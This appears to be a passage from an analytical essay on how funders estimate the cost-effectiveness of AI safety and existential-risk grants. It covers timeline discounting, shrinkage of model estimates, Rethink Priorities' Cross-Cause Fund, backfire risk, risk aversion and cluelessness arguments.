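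If the deadline comes two years sooner, the career lasts 1.6 years and yields 0.5 research years. This cuts the career by just over half but its output by nearly three quarters, because the lost years are the productive ones. The career's value falls by less than its output, since everyone else has less time too. If the field's total is 10,000 research years instead of 15,000, each remaining year is a larger share of it, and the career loses 58% of its value instead of 72%. An analyst who expects AI soon may also think it will be more dangerous, which would raise the value of any work finished in time.

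Nobody knows when the window will close, so it is more useful to multiply the value of future research by the chance that it will come in time. If the window has a 10% chance of closing each year, research two years from now has an 81% chance of still mattering, and research eight years from now, when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD, has a 43% chance. Adding the Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount reduces the value of research eight years from now to 7% of the value of research today. The Center based its 20% mainly on the advantage of being early in a growing field and noted that shorter timelines would raise the rate, so applying both discounts is probably not double counting.

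Under the Center's rate, one research year today is worth as much as six research years eight years from now. Some people think later research is worth more because it can use more advanced AI systems. If research gains 20% in value every year, one research year today is worth as much as 0.23 research years eight years from now. Switching between these views changes the value of a PhD programme relative to a workshop for working scientists by a factor of 26, which is easily enough to reverse their ranking.

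Short timelines are one reason for Coefficient Giving's rapid growth. It argues that money is worth more to organisations today than in two years because they need time to hire and plan. It has also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. But it says most of its work would be worth doing under long timelines too. Funders with that view don't have to plan around a single date, but they still have to decide how to divide their money between programmes that produce results in 2027 and programmes that produce them in 2035.

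### What funders publish

Funders publish much more about how much they give than about how much risk they expect each dollar to remove. In its 2026 announcement, Coefficient Giving describes the dollar amounts as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding, and gives no estimate of risk reduced. In the recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff say they have learned from hundreds of AI grants since 2015 by watching what each one did or didn't achieve. They can use that experience to judge whether a team does good research, but not to estimate how much a good paper lowers the risk of extinction.

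*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) describes a more formal method, in which forecasters estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a costly, documented action that relies on a project's recent work. Such uptake is a proxy for impact, but everyone can check the answers in two years.

*My cost effectiveness unit* is one of the few public attempts to estimate risk reduction per dollar. The post compares very different kinds of spending using one unit, a 1% improvement in the value of the future for every $5 billion, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the future's value per million dollars. One of its examples is a $50 million political fund for AI safety. The post assumes that the fund adds a 0.1% chance of the US government permanently handling AI very well, which would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 30 percentage points. On average, the fund therefore lowers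 the risk by 0.03 points. If the risk of takeover is 40%, the expected value of the future is 60% of its potential, so lowering the risk by one point raises that expected value by 1.67%. The fund therefore improves the future by 0.05%.

| Spending | Gain per $1 million, as a share of the future's value |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's lower bound for large grants against biological catastrophe, around 2020 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
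| The post's unit | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A $50 million political fund | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Backing one AI safety supporter for the US Congress | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last figure is 30,000 times the first. Some of that gap may reflect real differences, since the first is a cautious bound for spending at enormous scale and the last is for a cheap chance to swing one election. But the larger figures also come from multiplying several guesses, so a donor who ranks projects by them will tend to pick ones whose impact is overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

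Hazem's inputs give a much lower number. If the student costs $200,000 a year to employ, the career costs $720,000 and lowers the risk by 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per million dollars. If the risk of catastrophe were 25%, the reduction per million dollars would be 8.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Shrinkage on a logarithmic scale

When estimates differ by factors of thousands, their errors are better expressed as factors than as fixed amounts, because the errors come from multiplying uncertain inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent errors in a sum add up. If six independent inputs could each typically be off by a factor of six, their product would typically be off by a factor of about 80.

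The usual formula for combining a prior with a signal works on this scale, with orders of magnitude as the unit. Take some illustrative numbers. Before seeing any model, an analyst thinks that a million dollars typically lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so she gives about two chances in three to a true value between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. A cost-effectiveness model then gives 10⁻⁵, and she judges that its error has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The variances are 1 and 4, so

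weight on the model = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2

log₁₀ of the posterior median = 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × (−5) = −7.4

The posterior median is 10^(−7.4), or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The model's estimate was a thousand times her prior median, but it raised her median by a factor of only about four.

In the calculation that Amodei wrote up for GiveWell, very large claims eventually lowered the estimate. Here, a model that gave a figure ten times larger, 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵, would still raise the posterior median, but only by another 60%. The results differ because the prior here is a bell curve in orders of magnitude, which has a heavy tail of large effects when converted back to ordinary numbers.

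The tail also pulls the mean far above the median. The posterior variance is 1 × 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and for a distribution of this shape

mean = median × e^(0.8 × (ln 10)² ÷ 2) = 4 × 10⁻⁸ × 8.3 = about 3 × 10⁻⁷

For example, suppose a grant has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ and a 10% chance of lowering it by 10⁻⁵. The median effect is 10⁻⁸, but the average is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times larger. Low outcomes can't offset the high one because none can be below zero.

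An expected-value decision uses the mean. A thousand grants of $1 million each, all with this posterior and with effects that are independent and add up, should together lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, which is a thousand times the mean. A funder who multiplied the median instead would expect only 0.004 points, because the median misses the few grants that do most of the good. For any single grant, though, there is an 85% chance that the true effect is below the mean, and about two thirds of the mean comes from the best 5% of possibilities. Someone who prefers not to rely on unlikely successes has the same reason to hesitate here as with Tarsney's extinction grant.

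Analysts should take the mean only after applying shrinkage. The unadjusted model has a median of 10⁻⁵ and a spread of two orders of magnitude, which gives a mean of 0.4. Taken literally, this mean implies that a million dollars would lower the risk of catastrophe by 40 percentage points.

Even after shrinkage, the mean depends heavily on the assumed spreads. The prior median is 10⁻⁸ and the model's figure is 10⁻⁵ in every row below.

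| Spread of the prior (orders of magnitude) | Spread of the model's error | Weight on the model | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.5 | 2 | 36% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Widening the prior from 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude triples the median but multiplies the mean by 16. An analyst could hardly tell those two priors apart by introspection, and there is no record of past risk reductions to fit them to. Logarithms are also defined only for positive numbers, so every row excludes the possibility that the million dollars does nothing or causes harm.

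## When an intervention may do nothing or do harm

An analyst can keep the logarithmic scale for the size of an effect if she also estimates the chance that the intervention has any effect and the chance that the effect is good. The audit law might change nothing if developers pass every audit without altering what they build. It might also do harm, for instance by giving the public false confidence in a dangerous system.

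### How one model represents failure and harm

Rethink Priorities accounts for the chance that a project does nothing or does harm in its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, a 2023 software tool for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The user gives a probability distribution for each uncertain input, and the program runs 150,000 simulations. Each simulation draws a value for every input, then randomly determines whether the project works. It records the full benefit if the project works, and zero or a loss if it doesn't. Multiplying the benefit by the chance of success would give the same average, but it wouldn't show a cautious donor how often her money achieves nothing.

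The placeholder values for a small AI safety project are:

- a 96.4% chance of no effect
- a 70% chance that an effect, if there is one, is good, which leaves a 30% chance that it is bad
- a harmful effect 30% as large as the good effect would have been

The two 30% figures measure different things. The last one gives the size of the harm as a fraction of the benefit, not a 30% rise in the risk of extinction. If success would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, a backfire would raise it by 0.003 percentage points. Users can change all these values. For a very large AI project, the placeholder chance of no effect is 97.3%.

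With the values for a small project, 2,520 out of 100,000 such projects would lower the risk, 1,080 would raise it and 96,400 would do neither. Even the 2,520 would rarely change whether humanity survives. In the model, a project affects the risk for only a few decades, and in most simulations humanity either would survive those decades even without the project or dies out despite it.

By default, the model counts value for the next thousand years, with a population no larger than the Earth can support. If the user extends that limit, humanity spreads through space, and the result depends mostly on how fast it spreads and how long it lasts. The average can then switch between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next, and it settles only after billions. To see why, suppose a project prevents extinction in one simulation out of 100,000 and causes it in one out of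 200,000. It does more good than harm on average, but in about a fifth of all sets of 150,000 simulations, the extinctions it causes will outnumber those it prevents.

### How likely a project has to be good

Let p be the chance that an effect is good, and let h be the size of the harm as a share of the benefit. Then

expected effect = chance of any effect × [p − (1 − p) × h] × benefit if the project works

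With the placeholder values, this is 0.036 × (0.70 − 0.30 × 0.3), or 2.2% of the benefit. The project breaks even when the bracket is zero, which happens at

p = h ÷ (1 + h)

| Size of harm relative to benefit | Chance of being good needed to break even | Value of the bracket if p is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 10 | 91% | −2.30 |

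The break-even formula does not include the chance that a project has any effect. A funder who learns that a project is ten times less likely to have an effect than she thought should value it at a tenth as much, but she has no reason to think it harmful. Learning whether an effect would be good or bad can be worth more. If harm is twice as large as benefit, raising p, the probability that an effect is good, from 70% to 80% quadruples the project's value, and lowering it to 60% makes the value negative.

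The placeholder of 0.3 for h is generous. It would be reasonable if staff usually noticed a mistake and stopped, but it is less so for a political campaign that turns one party against AI regulation for twenty years.

The formula also works only if direction is unrelated to everything else. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value could be hugely negative. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 1,000, and a project is certain to have an effect, with harm as large as benefit. The project has a 90% chance of being good in the small future but only 45% in the large one. Its average chance of being good is 67.5%, so multiplying the averages gives +175 units. The correct figure is about −50, because the large future contributes nearly all the value and the project is more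 likely to do harm there.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

The usual example of harm from AI safety research is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose success from late 2022 drew a lot of money and competition into the industry. Critics argue that the research brought dangerous AI closer and left less time to prepare for it.

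Defenders reply that companies had commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions, and would soon have found this technique or a similar one. They add that most of the progress came from larger models and more computing power, and that safety researchers needed a working method before they could study its flaws.

Safety research that also speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI can lower or raise the overall risk of catastrophe, depending on the length of the speed-up. As a hypothetical example, suppose the research itself lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points, and each month of lost preparation raises it by 0.02 points. If dangerous AI arrives one month sooner, the overall risk falls by 0.03 points, but if it arrives three months sooner, the risk rises by 0.01 points.

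If somebody else would have found the technique anyway, the research did less good and less harm than it appears. If a company would have developed it two months later, the researchers caused at most a small speed-up, but they also deserve credit for only two months of whatever safety it provided. The model also represents this kind of research poorly, because it treats a project as either good or bad in a given simulation, and this one would be both.

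### Twelve projects and several attitudes to risk

A donor who cares only about the average outcome is indifferent between a sure small benefit and a risky large one with the same average. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy tested whether existential-risk projects still compare well with other causes for donors who dislike risk. She counted only people alive in the next 120 to 180 years, so that the result would not depend on vast numbers of people in the far future. She defined twelve scenarios for how $100 million spent on reducing existential risk might turn out, varying the chance of any effect (20% or 90%), the chance that an effect is good (55% or 90%), the relative size of any harm, and the reduction in risk if the project succeeds.

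For donors who care only about the average outcome, a project must cut existential risk by about 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. Six scenarios reach or nearly reach that level, and Duffy considers each of them plausible or at least possible.

Duffy then applied different kinds of risk aversion. A donor may dislike the chance that their money achieves nothing or does harm, which Duffy modelled in two ways. A donor may instead count any change in the probability of catastrophe as making a difference, and dislike the chance of having raised that probability. Or a donor may care most about avoiding the worst states of the world, whoever causes them. The table gives approximate values in years of healthy life per $1,000, adjusted for the donor's attitude to risk. The brackets show the chance of any effect and the chance that an effect,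 if there is one, is good.

| Project | Average only | Dislikes achieving nothing or doing harm, method 1 | Same, method 2 | Dislikes raising the probability of catastrophe | Dislikes the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 4 (90%, 90%) | 188 | 2 | 30 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 5 (90%, 55%) | 200 | −60 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| Scenario 7 (90%, 90%) | 844 | −16 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Scenario 9 (20%, 55%) | 806 | −500 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
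| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low value on hens | 73 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80 |

Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same average. Success in scenario 5 removes twice as much risk, but if the intervention has an effect, there is a 45% chance that the effect is harmful, compared with 10% in scenario 4. Even slight aversion to achieving nothing or doing harm makes scenario 5, and every other scenario with that 45% chance, worse than leaving the money unspent. With this aversion, scenario 9 goes from forty times as good as malaria nets to harmful.

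A simpler rule is to give harm more weight than benefit. In both scenarios, the harm is about 35% as large as the benefit. A donor who counts each unit of harm as four units of benefit would reject scenario 5, but she would have to count it as about 26 to reject scenario 4.

Duffy says that her two methods for the first kind of aversion give approximately the same results, but scenario 7 is worth −16 under one and 100 under the other. She also says that dislike of the worst outcomes favours existential-risk work relative to other causes, but in her table, scenario 4's tenfold lead over malaria nets nearly disappears under that attitude. Her finding about projects with a high chance of backfiring holds up best.

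It is also debatable whether a donor should mind that her own money made no difference. If a thousand donors each reject a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster, together they may allow the disaster to happen.

Duffy acknowledges that several of her assumptions favour existential-risk work. Every scenario has a positive average, no harm is larger than the benefit, and the chance of any effect is at least 20%, far above the 3.6% in the model's placeholder for a small AI project. Even without risk aversion, the value placed on animals can change the ranking. With Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can feel, cage-free campaigns are worth 1,132 on the same scale, more than any scenario except the three that Duffy calls implausible.

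### The Cross-Cause Fund

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which applies this kind of modelling to real donations. It pools donors' money and divides it among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, including a fund for AI safety run by Longview Philanthropy.

According to Rethink Priorities, the launch version of the model estimates each fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the funds under fourteen worldviews, which are sets of answers to questions such as how much a chicken matters, how much weight each period deserves and how much risk is acceptable. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering each fund's score as that fund receives money. It does this with nine ways of compromising between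 worldviews and averages the results.

The weight given to the last period can decide where the money goes. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example of a worldview that values only humans, ignores risk, and counts effects after year 500 at a tenth of their face value. The biosecurity fund scores about 10³¹ and GiveWell about 20,000, so biosecurity receives the whole $10 million. Biosecurity would still win if the weight were cut from a tenth to one in 10²⁰. Five of the fourteen worldviews, which together hold 30% of the total weight, therefore give no weight to effects more than a hundred years away.

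One attitude to risk in the model is scepticism about the best outcomes, under which outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile count in full and higher outcomes get rapidly less weight. In the worked example, this lowers the AI fund's score from 10³⁰ to about −3 × 10³¹, so the $10 million goes to GiveWell.

A score can become negative this way because the discount applies only to the best outcomes. The small AI project with the placeholder values has a 2.52% chance of doing good, so nearly all of its good outcomes fall in the top 2.5%. If they are all the same size, the discount reduces the expected benefit to about 0.35% of that size, while the expected harm is 0.32% of it. The project loses 99% of its value, and its score would be negative if a bad outcome were as large as a good one. A donor may have good reason to distrust extreme claims, but it is unclear why that would justify discounting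 only the favourable ones.

The method of compromise can matter as much as the worldviews. Suppose a donor has 80% confidence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the one that ignores risk. If she splits $10 million between the worldviews in proportion to her confidence, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the program instead averages the scores, weighted by her confidence, biosecurity gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than 20,000. Averaging has the same sensitivity to unlikely cases that troubled Tarsney.

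The launch version reduces the scores of all funds outside AI safety by the probability of a near-term AI catastrophe under a given worldview. The default is 40%, which Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities chose after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. He said that even a 90% discount would move little money to AI safety, because it wouldn't change the attitude toward long shots in each worldview. A later version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, has a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective. It also has one factor for effects that fade and another for effects whose direction nobody can judge.

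At launch, the recommended split gave 46% to animal welfare. One commenter doubted this share because AI might soon make current animal charities irrelevant. Davis replied that the discount accounts for this and that the charities can adapt. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page, the division among the catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest, because it depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution, of more than $700,000, followed the recommended split.

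Another commenter objected that the research team leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks and had little background in global health, which matters when so many inputs are judgments. Davis disputed that description of the team, said that no organisation in the field was unbiased, and asked critics to point to specific inputs. Vasco Grilo asked how the staff had arrived at the range for the number of hens each dollar helps, and Rethink Priorities found that it had published 3.6 to 22 instead of 3.6 to 29. He also argued that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use, and that the effect on ants and termites, which could be good or bad, might be larger than the effect on hens. Rethink Priorities declined to include such side effects until it could treat them consistently for every fund.

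The model includes effects on extinction despite similar doubts about them. Duffy defended including them by arguing that researchers have worked-out models of extinction risk and at least agree that extinction would be bad. She conceded that the model assumes a time of perils, and suggested that a discount like Bernard's for growing noise might improve it.

The model also cannot represent a project that becomes more likely to backfire as it grows. In the model, every fund only becomes less effective as it receives more money. This could be misleading for AI policy, where one group's blunder can hurt the chances of others lobbying the same legislature.

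### When no single probability seems justified

The formula for expected effect needs a value for p, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can justify one for effects in the distant future, a problem known as cluelessness. James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Hitler. The act's later effects mattered far more than its immediate one, and the bandit could not have foreseen them. Most acts probably have consequences on that scale, because they change who meets whom and which children are born.

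Hilary Greaves accepts the common reply that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out on average, in cases where there is no particular reason to expect either. The bandit, for example, had no more reason to fear a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to hope for a great doctor. But Greaves argues that many important choices are different, because there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no agreed way to weigh them. An audit law might catch dangerous faults, but it might also push development to countries without audits. These two possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume a p of 50%, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify 70%.

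An analyst with a zero-mean prior treats every case as symmetric before she sees a signal. Afterwards she always has a definite answer, since even a very noisy favourable signal gives her a small positive estimate. Someone who takes Greaves's problem seriously may prefer imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief as a range of values. On a common rule, one option is better than another only if it is better for every value in the range. If p for the audit law lies anywhere from 40% to 80%, and harm would be as large as benefit, the law is worth between −0.2 and +0.6 times the benefit. By this rule it is neither better nor worse than no law. Adding a small sure bonus, such as a saving of 0.01 times the benefit, wouldn't make it better, because part of the range would still be below zero.

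Growing noise affects such an analyst differently. Suppose she thinks any prior mean from −30 to +30 is reasonable, receives a signal of 100 at every horizon, and accepts a = 1/60.

| Year of the effect | Weight on the signal | Estimate with a prior mean of zero | Range with prior means from −30 to +30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80% | 80 | 74 to 86 |
| 60 | 50% | 50 | 35 to 65 |
| 200 | 23% | 23 | 0 to 46 |
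| 600 | 9% | 9 | −18 to 36 |

With a range of priors, the sign of the estimate is unknown after year 200. Those later years can also leave the sign of the total over many centuries unknown, even if the estimates for the first two centuries are positive.

The main objection to imprecise probabilities is that a funder has to act. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* concedes that it would be more candid to report the Cross-Cause Fund's split as a range, but a range doesn't determine how to divide a donation. That is a good reason to pick a number, though it doesn't make the number better supported. The ends of the range are also hard to justify, because an analyst who can't defend a prior mean of zero will struggle to explain why −30 is reasonable and −31 is not.

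A donor could set aside the effects whose direction she can't judge and base her decision on the rest, which is roughly how the Cross-Cause Fund's factor for cluelessness works. This favours malaria nets, whose early benefits are fairly clear. But the nets also affect population, politics and the climate for centuries, so a donor who chooses them this way has ignored their long-run effects too.

The problem is worse if important possibilities are missing from the analyst's list. Somebody assessing a law in 1900 could not have assigned a probability to its effects on nuclear deterrence, because nobody had thought of nuclear weapons. Recent work on such "unawareness" argues that an expected value calculated from known possibilities may be a poor estimate of the true one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that what happens is on the analyst's list, and the law is worth 10 units on average if it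 is. If she assumes that unlisted possibilities average zero, the law's expected value is 8 units. If their average could be anywhere from −100 to +100, the expected value could be anywhere from −12 to +28.

Some interventions may prepare people for surprises in general. A government with competent AI inspectors may cope better than one without them when a danger arises that nobody predicted. This supports work that keeps options open, but such work could still do harm, because inspectors could also entrench the wrong rules.

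*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) raises related doubts about the value of the future. Preventing extinction has enormous value only if life in the distant future will be good on balance. Kruus uses Karl Popper's argument that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because knowing a future discovery now would mean having already made it. Forecasting records also suggest that predictions lose their accuracy well within a century. Kruus concludes that if people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

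That conclusion depends on treating good and bad futures as symmetric, so that the distant future averages zero and only near-term benefits remain. An analyst with imprecise probabilities could not reach it, because on her view the distant future could make prevention much better or much worse than the health charity. Forecasting poorly is also far from knowing nothing. People generally try to make their lives better, and this gives some reason to expect more good than bad, though animals and digital minds might not share the benefit.

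### Effects more than a billion years away

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that effects more than a billion years from now should have no influence on present decisions. One of his arguments is that the universe may last forever, giving every act infinitely many good and bad consequences. Even a 0.1% chance of this leaves the sum of an act's effects undefined, whether the act is donating to charity or burning down a neighbour's house. A zero-mean prior for each year doesn't solve the problem, because an endless series of random gains and losses need not add up to a definite total. Analysts can avoid it by ignoring effects after the last stars burn out, but Schwitzgebel regards that as a concession, and if ignorance justifies that cutoff, it may justify a much earlier one.

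He also argues that people are clueless about the next billion years, and illustrates this with two deliberately outrageous calculations. In one, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity, but frightens any survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3% to 14.0%, so the war looks worthwhile. In the other, humanity is certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years and damage the planet in the process, so dolphins and their descendants would have a better billion years if humanity died out peacefully now. He endorses neither plan, but argues that the usual case for preventing extinction is no better supported over such a long period.

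One can reply that the stories aren't equally plausible, because the nuclear example needs the fear to last for 10,000 years, and if it wore off after 2,000, the war would lower humanity's chances. But that is evidence about thousands of years, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence about a billion. For that period, Schwitzgebel suggests that it might be best to treat an act as equally likely to make the world better or worse by any given amount. This resembles a zero-mean prior with no weight on the signal. The linear model for noise, by contrast, gives a signal about year one billion a weight of 6 in 100 million, so the signal can still matter if it is large enough.

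In his remaining argument, he grants that people can tell which acts are more likely to help, but claims that the chance of helping is negligible because small probabilities compound over time. Suppose a $100,000 donation has a one in a trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, and each tenfold increase in the number of lives is ten times less likely. Each step adds one expected life, so with a limit of 10⁵⁰ lives the total is 39 expected lives. If the initial chance is instead one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold increase is twenty times less likely, the total is only 0.0002 expected lives, however large the future is.

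Compounding is less damaging when the rate is uncertain, as with Tarsney's nullifying events. If such events are known to occur at a rate of one per million years, the chance that an effect lasts a billion years is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. If the analyst instead puts an exponential distribution with the same mean over the rate, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. To rely on that figure, however, she would need to trust the shape of her distribution very close to zero, where she has no data.

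Schwitzgebel supports spending on the next several hundred years, and much of the case for AI safety rests on benefits within that period. Duffy's scenarios stop at 180 years, and the calculation that valued a grant at 80,000 lives counted only people alive today. Schwitzgebel's argument is a problem for estimates like the score of 10³¹ for biosecurity, which depend almost entirely on people who would live much later.
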